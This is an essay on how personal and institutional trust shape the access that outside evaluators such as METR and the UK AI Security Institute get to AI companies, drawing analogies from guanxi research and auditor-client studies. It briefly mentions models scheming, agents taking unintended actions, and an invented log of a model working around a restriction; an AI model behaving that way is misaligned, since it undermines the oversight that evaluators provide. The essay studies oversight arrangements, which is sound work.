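# Personal and institutional trust between AI companies and their outside evaluators: what guanxi predicts when staff leave

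## Outside evaluators of AI companies, and two kinds of trust

An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from an AI company, that tests the company's models or reviews its claims about their safety. Frontier AI companies, the few developers that build the most capable models, also test their own products, but they have an obvious interest in the results, and governments, customers and the public have few other ways to check those results. The evaluator's work depends on trust, and much of that trust develops between particular people, such as a manager at the company who answers messages and a researcher at the evaluator who has kept the company's secrets before. Either of them may change jobs, and guanxi, the Chinese practice of building dealings on lasting ties between particular people, is an older case for comparison because many observers hold that such ties do not pass to a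 successor.

### What an evaluator does and what it has to see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks mainly for scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit US research lab, builds open tools for examining how AI systems behave and why. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cyber attack and biology, and for weaknesses in their safeguards.

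For most of its history, METR measured what AI agents can do, from suggesting small code edits to carrying out AI research without help. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It applies these methods in evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

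All of this requires several kinds of access. Evaluators need to use the model, preferably before release and with the safeguards off, because refusals reveal little about what the model could do. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a chosen task, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Evaluators can compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, to find out when a behaviour first appeared. Logs record what the model did in the company's daily use, outside any test. Staff can explain how they trained the model and what a puzzling log entry means, and internal documents show the reasoning behind a safety claim. Evaluators can rerun the model if they doubt a result, but they cannot tell from the logs alone which ones are missing.

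OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 shows how much the form of access matters. Before the release, the company gave several early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could take in more text at once and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the tests that the team would need both fine-tuning access and the final version to judge the risks reliably. METR later objected when people called it an auditor of GPT-4 or of Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations because it had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect a decision to release.

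In most places a company can still refuse an outside evaluator. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The power is the Commission's, and private evaluators get no right of access of their own. The British government set up its institute without legal power to demand access to models. METR said that whether it expanded its third-party evaluations would depend partly on whether governments would mandate access and whether companies would be keen to provide it. Without a mandate, someone inside the company has to want the evaluator there and argue for it against colleagues who worry about leaks, delay or embarrassment.

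### Three relations of trust

Trust in AI evaluation can mean any of three relations. The company trusts the evaluator to keep its secrets and judge it fairly, since a leaked training method could help a competitor and a careless reading of one alarming log could do lasting damage. The evaluator trusts the company to show it what matters, including material the evaluator did not know to ask for. The public, including legislators and customers who will never see the evidence, trusts the evaluator to be independent and to report what it found whether or not the company likes it.

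An invented example shows how the two kinds of trust can diverge. Ruth runs safety testing at an AI company, and Daniel leads reviews at an evaluator. They shared an office as students and still go climbing together. One day Ruth sends Daniel a log he had not requested, which shows the model working around a restriction, because she knows he will keep it to himself and not overinterpret it. Daniel believes her when she says the rest of the folder is complete, since she has warned him before when it was not. His report draws on better evidence than a stranger would have had, and it concludes that the risk is low. Then a newspaper writes about the climbing trips. The report may be entirely true, but readers now have reason to wonder whether Daniel would have published a harsh verdict on Ruth's work, and they cannot find out.

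So the friendship made the company and the evaluator trust each other more, but it made the public trust the evaluator less. It may also have made Daniel less careful. Ruth can vouch only for what she has seen, so his trust in her is a good guide to the company's candour only as long as she knows what the company knows. Her honesty does not help him if another team kept a log from her.

The clearest rules meant to protect evaluators' independence concern money. METR is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It discloses that it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies. Its stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant assessments. Friendships are harder to check than donations, which readers can compare with a list of donors. An evaluator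 that banned all friendly contact would also lose some of the candour that makes its reports worth reading.

### Trust in persons and trust in institutions

Personal trust is confidence in a particular person, based on past dealings with them or on an introduction by someone else. Institutional trust is confidence in a role, an organisation or a rule, whoever fills the post. Daniel's trust in Ruth is personal. A reader who accepts a laboratory's measurements because an authorised body has certified the laboratory has institutional trust, and probably could not name anyone who works there.

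*Production of Trust* (1986), by the American sociologist Lynne Zucker, examines the American economy between 1840 and 1920, when migration and the instability of firms broke up many of the local dealings that had sustained trust, and formal institutions partly replaced them. Zucker distinguished three kinds of trust by their source. Process-based trust comes from past exchange, such as the other side having kept its word last time. Characteristic-based trust comes from attributes that one party sees in the other, such as ethnic group, religious affiliation, age or role in an organisation (Kotlarsky, Oshri and van Fenema, *Building Trust in Globally Distributed Teams*, 2008). Institution-based trust comes from formal arrangements such as professional licences and regulation.

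All of these can operate between an AI company and an evaluator. A company may admit a reviewer who handled the last model discreetly, one who trained in the same research group as its staff, or one who has signed an enforceable contract. Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, including Zucker, proposed in *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (2017) that different degrees of uncertainty call for different bases of trust. If that is right, an arrangement that works for buying standard parts may not work for testing frontier models, where the methods are new and neither side knows beforehand what the tests will show.

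Zucker's scheme does not correspond exactly to the difference between persons and institutions. A company that has worked with the same evaluator on five models has a history with both the organisation and the two or three people who did the work. Both histories count as past exchange, but only the one with the people stops when they leave. Institutions complicate the difference too. Möllering (2005) argues that people can base their trust in one another on institutions, which they then have to trust as well. A non-disclosure agreement may make it easier for Ruth's employer to trust Daniel, but the employer is then relying on the agreement and on the courts that would enforce it.

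The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished personal trust from system trust in a book first published in German in 1968. The current English edition, in *Trust and Power* (Luhmann 2017), gives them separate chapters. According to the summary in *Personal Trust and System Trust in the Sharing Economy* (Gruber 2020), Luhmann argued that trust lets people act without first working through everything that might go wrong. In a small community, people can look into one another's motives. In a large society with a fine division of labour, nobody can know everyone they depend on, so people rely largely on trust in systems instead of examining each person. For example, people accept banknotes without inquiring into the character of the central bank's staff.

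Luhmann (2000) later changed his terms. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* reserves the word "trust" for situations in which a person could have chosen otherwise and the possible damage exceeds the advantage sought. Parents who hire a babysitter, for example, could have stayed at home, and they will regret their own decision if the evening goes badly. "Confidence", in this narrower sense, is the attitude of someone who considers no alternative, like a person who leaves the house every morning without a weapon. When confidence fails, people blame something outside themselves. A relation can shift between the two kinds; for example, confidence may become trust once people see that they could avoid the relation.

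An executive who lets an evaluator in when the law would have allowed a refusal is trusting in Luhmann's strict sense, and will have to answer for the decision if something leaks. A legal duty to give access would remove that choice, and the company's attitude would move towards confidence in the law and in the office that enforces it. The public's attitude is also closer to confidence, because most people cannot opt out of a world with powerful AI systems and hardly anyone can assess an evaluator's staff individually. A scandal can still destroy that confidence. Luhmann's example is the discovery that scientists have falsified data to publish a spectacular result, which may cause confidence to collapse suddenly.

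### Where an organisation fits

Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, regards system trust as sturdier than personal trust, which seems at first to contradict this. Personal trust builds up as one person takes small risks and the other responds well, and a single wrong can quickly upset it. Trust in a system such as money grows from the repeated experience that it works, and it is diffuse enough to outlast individual disappointments. Morgner adds that people and organisations have an address, whereas systems do not, so one cannot write a letter to the economy. Trust in a person or organisation depends on what they do next. On this view an evaluator belongs with persons, and its good name is much more fragile than the public's general belief in measurement or science.

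Kroeger (2012), in *Trusting Organisations*, places trust in organisations between personal trust and system trust. Like system trust, it concerns aims, roles and routines more than anyone's character, but as with personal trust, people compare organisations, test them over repeated dealings and choose among them. Kroeger also explains that an outsider who deals with a reliable employee may take that conduct as typical of the organisation and extend some of their trust to it. But if the employee seems decent in spite of the firm, the trust stays with the employee. Employees sometimes have reason to encourage this, since a close tie with an important outsider gives them influence inside the firm.

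Kroeger's study of British book publishing found both outcomes. Some authors were so close to their editors that they followed them to competitors. But a production director at one publishing house said that it had had a high-trust relationship with its chief printers for sixty to seventy years, longer than anyone had worked at either firm. Three other people, including the printing company's former sales director, confirmed this. Kroeger attributes such lasting trust to staff passing on their ways of dealing with a partner. Sometimes a newcomer learns these by working alongside the person who is leaving, but more often colleagues have already picked them up and teach them to new arrivals.

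The printing case is a single example based on the memories of people in the trade, but it is enough to show that trust between firms can outlast the careers of those who began it. It may differ from the editors' case because of the kind of service. An author relies on one editor's taste, whereas a publisher can inspect printed books and expect the next batch to look like the last. Evaluation resembles both services, since several competent people can run a standard test, but a judgement about which logs matter depends heavily on who makes it.

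Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998), in *Does Trust Matter?*, measured trust between individuals and trust between organisations separately. They studied 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in electrical equipment manufacturing, using a structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once. The two kinds of trust were related but distinct, and they played different roles in negotiation and in the performance of the exchange. The researchers found some support for a link from trust to performance, although its precise form differed from what they had expected. Gulati and Sytch (2008) count the study among those that associate higher trust with lower negotiation costs and less conflict.

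In *Interorganizational Trust*, Zaheer and Harris (2006) define trust between organisations as the extent to which the members of one organisation share a trusting attitude towards another. They warn against treating an organisation as a person with its own feelings. An AI company trusts an evaluator in this sense if its lawyers, security staff and researchers broadly agree that the evaluator is safe to admit. If Ruth is the only employee who thinks so, the company has little trust of this kind.

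Research has found that the two kinds of trust are distinct but related, so one could outlast the other, though this can't be counted on. Zaheer and Harris also review a 1992 study by Seabright and colleagues on why relationships between organisations end. Attachment between the people who handled the relationship made a break less likely, and a break could follow if their commitment weakened. That supports the view that individuals hold such relationships together, whereas the evidence on the printers supports the opposite view. None of this research deals with the public's trust in an evaluator, because a buyer of electrical equipment doesn't need to convince the public that its supplier is independent.

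Suppose Ruth takes a job elsewhere. Her successor inherits her title and the contract with the evaluator but has never met Daniel. The successor may go on sharing secrets, or may send only what the contract lists. Daniel can no longer expect a call about a missing log. Readers who disliked the friendship may think better of his next report, even if he had less information when he wrote it. Which kind of trust survives when a named person leaves: the company's trust in the evaluator, the evaluator's trust in the company, or the public's trust in the evaluator's independence?

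## Guanxi and the ways a personal tie can be passed on

The Chinese word guanxi can refer to almost any relation, even one between two concepts. In business research it usually means a personal tie in which people have obligations to each other and expect favours to be returned. Scholars of Chinese management have argued since at least the 1990s about whether a company can keep such a tie when the employee who formed it leaves. Their evidence comes from sales, hiring and supply contracts, so it applies to Ruth and Daniel only by analogy, and the analogy needs testing before anyone relies on it.

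### How a tie forms

In 1947, the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong compared a person's relations in traditional Chinese society to the ripples around a stone dropped in water. Everyone is at the centre of their own ripples, with close kin nearest and acquaintances further out, and what they owe another person depends on the distance. Fei likened Western organisations to bundles of straw, where it is clear who belongs and members of the same kind have the same claims. In the ripple picture, someone who takes over a job does not inherit the previous holder's place in other people's ripples.

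Kwang-kuo Hwang, a psychologist in Taiwan, built a model on similar ideas in *Face and Favor* (1987). In the model, one person controls something another wants, such as a job or a supply contract, and has to decide whether to help. Within the family, the decision depends on need. With a stranger, both sides look for a fair exchange, and the relation ends when the business does. Hwang called the ties between these two extremes mixed ties, which include those with friends, classmates, neighbours and colleagues. The person asked for help in a mixed tie knows that the two will meet again, that the other will owe something in return, and that mutual acquaintances may hear about a refusal. *Chinese Guanxi* (Chen, Chen and Huang, 2013), a review of more than 200 journal articles, places most guanxi at work and in business in this middle category, where affection and calculation are hard to separate.

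In an invented example, Lin is the sales manager of a company that makes bearings, and Zhao buys parts for a pump factory. They went to the same engineering college, some years apart. A shared college is a guanxi base, an existing connection from which a tie can start. Other bases include kinship, a home town, a former workplace and even a surname. A teacher they both admire introduces them over dinner and speaks well of Lin. A few months later, Lin gets a rush order to Zhao over a public holiday, though the contract doesn't require it. The next year, Zhao tells him that a rival has offered her a lower price, so that he has time to respond. Neither of them repays a favour at once or works out its exact value. If Zhao sent Lin a cheque for the holiday delivery, he would probably think she wanted no further dealings.

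Several Chinese terms describe their relationship. Renqing is the sense of obligation that a favour creates, or the favour itself. Ganqing is affection, which the two build over meals and shared troubles. Mianzi, usually translated as face, is a person's standing in the eyes of others. The teacher risked some of his own face by vouching for Lin, and Lin knows it. Xinren is trust, which here means Zhao's expectation that Lin will treat her well when she can't check. The terms overlap, and Chen and colleagues complain that some models of guanxi include several of them without showing how they differ.

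Much of this is never written down. *East meets West* (Shaalan, Reast and colleagues, 2013) compares guanxi with relationship marketing, the mainly Western practice in which a company as a whole builds lasting relations with its customers. Promises in relationship marketing are usually explicit and have a deadline, while those in guanxi are often implicit, and people accumulate favours without agreeing when they will call them in. Lin's successor could inherit the customer file and every contract in it without learning that Zhao once warned Lin about a rival.

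Shaalan and colleagues also hold that in guanxi the relationship exists before the first transaction. The surveys that Chen and colleagues review give this only limited support. In a 1998 study by Farh and others of 212 business relationships among 32 executives in mainland China, 82.4 per cent began in ordinary work, 10.7 per cent were with classmates, 4.4 per cent with relatives and 2.4 per cent with people from the same birthplace. In a later study of 105 managers, 60 per cent of the ties in their networks came from work, 25.6 per cent came from contacts outside it, and the other 14.5 per cent were with kin and friends from before their careers. Farh's executives did trust their partners more when they had a school, family or birthplace in common. But a successor who shares no school or home town with a client starts in the same position as most of these managers did in most of their ties.

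### Four things that "transferable" can mean

Arias (1998) warned that when an employee leaves a firm, their guanxi connections leave too, a warning that Shaalan and colleagues repeat. Tsang, who asked in the same year whether guanxi could give a company a lasting competitive advantage, saw the same problem. The point is plausible, but Shaalan and colleagues' study is conceptual and follows no actual departures. Other scholars think that guanxi can be transferred, or at least that firms can use it. Park and Luo (2001), in *Guanxi and organizational dynamics*, argue that Chinese firms develop guanxi strategically, exchanging favours with competitors and government authorities to make up for weaknesses in their own position and resources. This strategy would make little sense if firms had no control at all over the ties their managers formed.

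These views conflict less than they seem to, because "transferable" can refer to quite different events. Suppose that Lin gives notice.

Before leaving, Lin takes his replacement, Wu, to dinner with Zhao and promises that Wu will look after her as he did. This is introduction, in which a trusted person passes on trust by vouching for a newcomer. It is an ordinary way for guanxi to grow, and Lin himself met Zhao through it. A 1997 study by the sociologist Yanjie Bian, which Chen and colleagues describe, suggests that it can work well. Bian used a survey of 1,008 adults to examine job searches in 1988, when government authorities still controlled employment. People who reached those authorities through an intermediary got better jobs than people who used a direct tie, and the intermediaries tended to have strong ties with both sides. Lin therefore has to be close to both women and willing to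 risk some of his face on how Wu behaves, so a friendly email from him would not be enough.

If Lin leaves without introducing Wu to Zhao, Wu has to rely on succession, in which trust passes to whoever takes over a post simply because they hold it. Zhao may be polite and keep ordering bearings, since the price and quality are the same, but she has no particular reason to tell Wu what the rival has offered. Arias's claim is mainly that trust does not pass by succession, which is compatible with Lin being able to pass on the tie by introduction.

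Lin may also have joined the rival. Portability is the degree to which a person who leaves takes the trust to a new employer. It is high if Zhao moves her orders to the rival, and lower if her factory has designed its pumps around the old bearings or her superiors insist on the old supplier. High portability makes an introduction less likely, because Lin would be helping Wu keep a customer Lin wants for himself. An introduction depends on the goodwill of the person who is leaving, and by then the old employer has little influence over them.

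The bearing company could have protected itself earlier by pooling, which means turning the ties of individual staff into ties the whole organisation can use. It could have sent an engineer along on Lin's visits, introduced Zhao to its director, and honoured the favours Lin had promised even when they were expensive. Zhao would then know several people at the company and would have seen it keep Lin's promises. This takes time, so starting after Lin resigned would probably be too late.

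How well pooling works also depends on the kind of tie. To explain how guanxi between individuals shifts to the firm, Zhang and Zhang (2006), as reported by Chen and colleagues, first sorted ties into obligatory ones with kin, reciprocal ones with friends and acquaintances, and utilitarian ones such as those between buyers and sellers. Any competent colleague could probably take over Lin's utilitarian tie with a customer, but a cousin of Lin's feels a duty to Lin and to nobody else at the company. Lin's tie with Zhao, a friendship that grew out of trade, falls somewhere in between.

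The evidence that firms benefit from guanxi is clearer. In a meta-analysis that Chen and colleagues discuss, Luo, Huang and Wang (2012) combined 53 studies covering 20,212 organisations and found a positive, statistically significant relationship between guanxi and performance. Ties with business partners had the larger effect on operations, and ties with government had the larger effect on economic results. This does not show that firms own the ties, because most research on the guanxi of firms adds up personal ties. One widely used questionnaire, for example, asks how far a firm's top managers have used personal connections with managers at buyers, suppliers and competitors, so Lin's company would score well until he left.

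### What guanxi predicts for evaluators

Ruth and Daniel, the safety manager and the evaluator who go climbing together, have a tie with most of these components. Their base is the student office they once shared, she does him favours that the contract doesn't mention, and he is discreet in return. If such ties work like guanxi, they should have four consequences, which researchers could look for in any evaluation relationship.

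1. Candid information falls when a contact leaves, though the contract is unchanged. A contract cannot list a log that nobody outside knows about, such as the one Ruth sent Daniel as a favour. Two studies in the review by Chen and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. In an organisation whose staff worked in distant locations, employees were more likely to share knowledge through the official computer system where they had trustworthy ties with one another. In the other study, membership of the in-group explained nearly 30 per cent of the variation in information sharing. Both studies looked inside organisations, however, and the effect may differ between a company and an evaluator, where lawyers and security staff also have a say in what goes out.

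2. A successor starts near zero unless the leaver introduces them. Daniel's first request to Ruth's replacement should get him the contractual minimum. A meeting at which Ruth vouches for him should improve on this in a way that written handover notes do not. "Near zero" refers to personal trust, since the replacement may already think well of the evaluator as an organisation. It also refers only to the start, because two strangers who work together can form a tie of their own, as most of the Chinese managers did. Someone who leaves in anger, or whom the company dismisses, is unlikely to make the introduction.

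3. The leaver carries the trust elsewhere. If Ruth joins another AI company, Daniel should find it easier to get access there than an equally good evaluator who has never met her. Overseas Chinese family firms are an extreme case of this. The anthropologist Mayfair Yang (2002), in *The Resilience of Guanxi and its New Deployments*, cites research in which the personal networks between such firms and their suppliers and buyers often outlast the firms themselves. Ruth can take only the trust with her, though. The logs belong to her old employer, and she will need a post with some authority at the new one before the trust is of much use to Daniel.

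4. Mutual obligation makes unwelcome findings costly to report. Daniel owes Ruth for the log, and a harsh report would cost her face with the colleagues who never wanted him there. Writers on the ethics of guanxi have long worried that duties to a particular person can override duties to the public, and the worry extends to guanxi between auditors and their clients. A study of supervisors and subordinates by Law and others (2000), which Chen and colleagues review, suggests where to look for the effect. Subordinates who had closer guanxi with their supervisor, measured by such things as gifts and dinner invitations, had a better chance of bonuses and promotion but did not get higher performance ratings. If evaluation is similar, Daniel's test scores would stay honest, and the friendship would affect how soon or how prominently he reported a failure. The cost should fall once Ruth leaves, since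 he owes her successor nothing.

The fall in information could have other causes. A company that becomes more secretive may both drive out its safety manager and cut back its dealings with evaluators, in which case her departure didn't cause the fall. A new manager may also answer fewer questions because she doesn't yet know where the logs are. A recovery soon after an introduction would support the guanxi explanation, as would Daniel getting better information from Ruth's new employer while her old company's policy stayed the same. The explanation would be weaker if a stranger in Ruth's post went on sharing as much as she had.

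### Whether guanxi fades as institutions grow stronger

Evaluators may need personal ties only because their field has so few rules yet. The American sociologist Douglas Guthrie made a similar argument about China in *The Declining Significance of Guanxi in China's Economic Transition* (1998). In his account, guanxi depends on the institutional structure of society rather than on culture, and changes as the institutions do. From interviews with officials and managers of state enterprises in Shanghai, he concluded that the use of personal connections in urban industry was declining now that markets allocated goods and the state had introduced formal legal procedures.

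Yang, whose earlier work Guthrie had criticised, objected to his method and sample. Guthrie held his two-hour interviews on factory grounds, where colleagues might overhear, and few Chinese people would publicly admit to a practice that borders on corruption, least of all to a foreign researcher. The large firms in the study were close to the city government and already had good official connections, so their managers had little need to cultivate more. Managers of smaller enterprises lower in the hierarchy tended to tell Guthrie that guanxi was as important as ever, or more so.

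In Yang's view, guanxi had shifted from everyday purchases to business. City dwellers could now buy televisions, train tickets and lean meat without connections, but entrepreneurs still needed them to get bank loans, state contracts and tax concessions. Blat, the Soviet-era exchange of favours, had changed in a similar way in Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, people stopped using it to obtain consumer goods, and businesses began using it with the tax, customs and banking authorities.

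Yang's objection to the interviews is serious, and it would apply equally to research on AI evaluation, since a safety manager will not readily tell an interviewer that an evaluator got in because the two are friends. But Yang relied on participant observation and informal conversation, which cannot easily show whether a practice is becoming more or less common across an economy. The statistical evidence partly supports each side. Chen and colleagues list several studies in which the effect of guanxi on firm performance shrank as market reforms deepened. The 2012 meta-analysis found such a decline for ties with government, but ties with business partners remained valuable.

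Bian's *The Increasing Significance of Guanxi in China's Transitional Economy* (2013) offers a model that could fit both results, in which the importance of guanxi depends on institutional uncertainty and market competition. Bian's later review, *The Prevalence and the Increasing Significance of Guanxi* (2018), examines why its influence can hold steady, grow or shrink as markets develop. If institutional uncertainty keeps personal ties important, AI evaluation in 2026 should depend on them heavily, because access is still mostly at the company's discretion. Evaluators also resemble the kinds of business that gain most from guanxi. According to Chen and colleagues, managers' ties do more for small firms than for large ones, and more in services than in manufacturing, and most outside evaluators are small organisations that provide a service.

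*How much does interpersonal guanxi matter to business performance?* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2024) found that personal guanxi helped performance more where firms depended heavily on each other. This finding is harder to apply here because an evaluator without a legal right of access depends on the company, but the company can usually release its model without the evaluator. Ruth therefore has less to lose than Daniel if the tie lapses, and her successor may see no reason to renew it.

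Better laws might also change what the ties are for without ending them. If guanxi moves as Yang describes, Daniel would no longer need a friend to let him in once he had a legal right of access. He would still want someone to explain a puzzling log frankly or tell him which question he had forgotten to ask, and it is hard to write a law that requires either.

### The same pattern in Western business

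Perhaps none of this is especially Chinese. In *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that personal relations shape economic life in modern market societies too. People trust a business partner because of their own past dealings, or those of someone they know, much more than because of institutions or a general morality. Over time, business partners also form a social relationship and come to expect that neither will take advantage of the other. Granovetter drew on Stewart Macaulay's 1963 study of American manufacturers, conducted in Wisconsin, in which a salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to twenty-five years and traded gossip about shortages and price rises.

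Other comparisons support Granovetter. Shaalan and colleagues cite research suggesting that customers who had bonded with a salesperson might stay loyal to the store only while that person worked there. Yang likens the state managers who denied practising guanxi to Ivy League graduates of the 1950s who denied that the old boys' network had helped them.

This mostly supports the four predictions. If American salesmen take their customers with them when they change jobs, the same can happen at AI companies in California, even if those companies don't resemble Chinese firms. Granovetter also warned that the trust in such ties gives a dishonest partner more opportunity to cheat. If Ruth ever decided to withhold a log from Daniel, she could deceive him more easily than she could a stranger.

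Guanxi should not be treated as a fixed national trait. Yang describes how Western opinion of it has changed. Modernisation theorists of the 1950s and 1960s blamed Chinese personal ties for the country's backwardness. When East Asian economies boomed, commentators counted family and kinship ties as an asset, and after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 they attacked the same ties as "crony capitalism". The practice also varies a good deal within China. In one study of distribution channels that Chen and colleagues report, firms with family or friendship ties to their partners saw less opportunism from those partners, while firms with purely instrumental ties saw more. The four predictions therefore apply to ties built on favours, obligation and introductions anywhere, and are not specific to Chinese evaluators or Chinese AI companies.

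Research on guanxi adds to Granovetter's theory a closer look at the tie between two people. Chen and colleagues observe that Western research on social networks has given this tie limited attention, because it treats such ties as parts of a larger structure. A network map would show that Ruth and Daniel are connected, and perhaps that hardly anyone else connects their organisations. Researchers on guanxi also ask who vouched for whom at the start, what each now owes the other, and what happens between them outside work. Western questionnaires about supervisors and subordinates cover only relations on the job, whereas one Chinese questionnaire covers gifts and dinners, and would presumably have picked up the climbing trips. The prediction about unwelcome findings depends on these details, since a map of who knows whom gives no reason to expect that a favour in March will affect a report in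 June.

The surrounding network still matters when somebody leaves. *Reconceptualizing and Redirecting Research on Guanxi* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports little consensus in the field and proposes studying guan, the tie between two people, together with xi, the network around it. If Ruth is the only person Daniel knows at the company, he needs her to introduce him before she leaves. If he has also worked closely with two of her colleagues, either of them can vouch for him when her successor arrives.

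## Financial auditors: clients who follow a partner, and rules that replace the partner

Few studies of guanxi follow what happens when someone leaves. Financial auditing has much better records, because listed companies publish the name of their audit firm, and in China the individual auditors also sign the report. An auditor checks a company's accounts for shareholders, who cannot inspect the books themselves, but depends on the company's managers for access and on the company for the fee. The partner who leads the audit, a senior member of the audit firm and usually a part-owner, may deal with the same finance director for years. When partners change firms or firms close, researchers can see whether clients follow the partner. They can also check whether auditors with close ties to a client let more errors through than auditors with none.

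### Whether clients follow the partner or stay with the firm

*Role of Individual Attachments in the Dissolution of Interorganizational Relationships* (Seabright, Levinthal and Fichman, 1992), which Zaheer and Harris reviewed, used a case-control design to compare clients that changed auditor with clients that did not. A client whose needs had changed, perhaps because it had outgrown its auditor, was more likely to leave. Personal attachments made a break less likely and also weakened the effect of changed needs. A personal tie can therefore keep a company with an auditor that no longer suits it. But as long as the partner stays at the firm, nobody can tell whether a loyal client would follow the partner elsewhere or stay with the firm.

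Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest audit firms until 2002, when a US jury convicted it of obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.) Every client needed a new auditor, but many of Andersen's city offices joined one of the four remaining large firms more or less as a group, so many clients could choose to follow their old team. Casella Waste Systems hired KPMG in May 2002 because it expected Andersen's Boston team to go there. The Boston office joined PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) instead, and less than four weeks later Casella dropped KPMG and hired PwC.

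Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, traced 407 former Andersen clients that moved to one of the four large firms. They counted a client as following its team if it hired whichever firm had taken over the Andersen office that signed its last audit report. By this measure, 226 clients, or 56 per cent, followed their team. If the clients had chosen among the four firms at random, about a quarter would have done so.

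The measure is rough. It doesn't show whether the same partner kept doing the audit, although people at the large firms told the researchers that teams had stayed largely intact when the client followed them. The researchers also had to leave out some of Andersen's biggest offices, including New York, Houston and Chicago, because staff from the same office often went to more than one firm.

Clients that followed had used Andersen for 10.7 years on average, about as long as the clients that left (10.8 years). This counts against the idea that ties simply strengthen with time, though years with a firm are a poor measure of years with a partner, who may have arrived recently. The local market mattered much more. The odds of following were 264 per cent higher where Andersen had had the most clients in an industry and state, either because its people knew the industry best or because there was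 hardly anyone else to hire. The odds were 41 per cent lower for clients with an outside shareholder who held at least 5 per cent of the shares. Large investors apparently wanted to cut ties with Andersen, even if the managers would have liked to keep the auditors they knew.

The clients with the most aggressive accounts were also more likely to follow. Blouin and colleagues measured aggressiveness by discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, and the discretionary portion is what a statistical model cannot explain from the company's circumstances. A rise of one standard deviation in discretionary accruals raised the odds of following by 55 per cent. The researchers think these companies wanted to avoid the cost of defending old judgements to a new auditor. The companies may instead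 have hoped to keep a lenient auditor.

Chinese data can show whether clients follow an individual auditor, because at least two auditors must personally sign each listed company's audit report. Chen, Su and Wu (2009), in *Forced Audit Firm Change, Continued Partner-Client Relationship, and Financial Reporting Quality*, used these signatures to study clients that had to change audit firms. As in the Andersen case, the clients that did more to manage their reported profits were more likely to follow their former partner to a new firm.

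Clients also follow partners when nothing forces them to move. In a preliminary paper, *Auditor-Client Bonding and Audit Quality*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2009) examined 664 voluntary changes of audit firm in China from 1995 to 2005. In 74 of them (11 per cent), the same auditor signed for the client before and after the change. They also cite a US survey by Whisenant, in which managers attributed 61 of 1,135 changes between 1992 and 1996 (about 5 per cent) to following their partner. The US figure is probably too low, because many companies gave no reason.

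These percentages seem small partly because most changes of audit firm have nothing to do with a departing partner. The share of a departing partner's clients that follow is more informative. The 74 Chinese cases involved 34 partners. In the year before they moved, these partners signed for 58 clients that would follow them and 48 that would not. The share that followed is again a little over half, but it must be lower among all departing partners, because the sample contains only those who took at least one client.

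Clients who follow a partner to another firm may value the partner's way of working as much as the personal relationship. After the Chinese audit firm Da-Hua merged with Ernst & Young (EY) in 2002, 30 of its 46 domestically listed clients left within three years. Chen, Su and Wu (2011), in *Auditor Changes Following a Big 4 Merger with a Local Chinese Firm*, found ordinary reasons for the early departures, such as changes in the client's own structure and disputes over accounting. The 13 clients that left in 2004 did not differ in these respects from those that stayed. The researchers concluded that these clients followed their partners to a local firm mainly to gain more freedom in their financial reporting. In interviews, these clients called the merged firm uncooperative and too averse to risk.

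The Danish competition authority once tried to stop partners from taking clients with them to a new firm. In 2014, 48 partners left KPMG's Danish firm for EY, along with their staff. KPMG's international organisation then founded a new Danish firm that shared little with the old one except the name. As a condition of the merger with EY, the authority barred the partners who had moved from working for their old clients for two and a half years.

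*EY and KPMG Merger* (Kacanski, Klarskov Jeppesen and Wang, 2025) followed 74 listed Danish companies from 2012 to 2017. It used a model that estimates whether a pattern in a network, such as a company returning to the same partner, occurs more often than expected given the rest of the network. KPMG's former clients tended to choose the new KPMG when the analysis was by firm, but strongly tended to follow the partners who had gone to EY when it was by individual partner. Kacanski and colleagues conclude that personal ties were strong enough to outlast the waiting period.

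These two results are hard to combine into an account of a typical client, and the sample is small. Still, the preference for the new KPMG is good evidence of institutional trust, since the clients stayed with the name after most of the people behind it had left. So audit clients place trust in both individual auditors and firms. Clients clearly do follow auditors they trust to new firms, often enough that regulators worry about it, but in the best American sample more than four in ten did not follow their team.

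### What close ties do to an auditor's judgement

An auditor who is satisfied with the accounts gives a clean opinion. Otherwise the auditor gives a modified opinion, which warns readers about a problem. In China a modified opinion usually lowers the share price, requires managers to explain it in the annual report, and can count against the company when the stock exchange decides whether to delist it. A finance director who knows the auditor socially therefore has good reason to ask for leniency.

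*Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) uses hand-collected data on Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as an executive of the client. A shared university is the same kind of guanxi base that brought Lin and Zhao together. These connected auditors were more likely to give favourable opinions, especially to clients in financial distress. Their clients reported higher discretionary accruals and were more likely to correct their profits downwards later. The auditors also earned higher fees, which Guan and colleagues interpret as a sign of favours returned.

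Share prices also responded less to the profits that these clients announced. Investors may not have known about the school ties, but they behaved as though the figures were less reliable. In this case, the tie helped the two people who shared it but measurably reduced the public's trust in the result.

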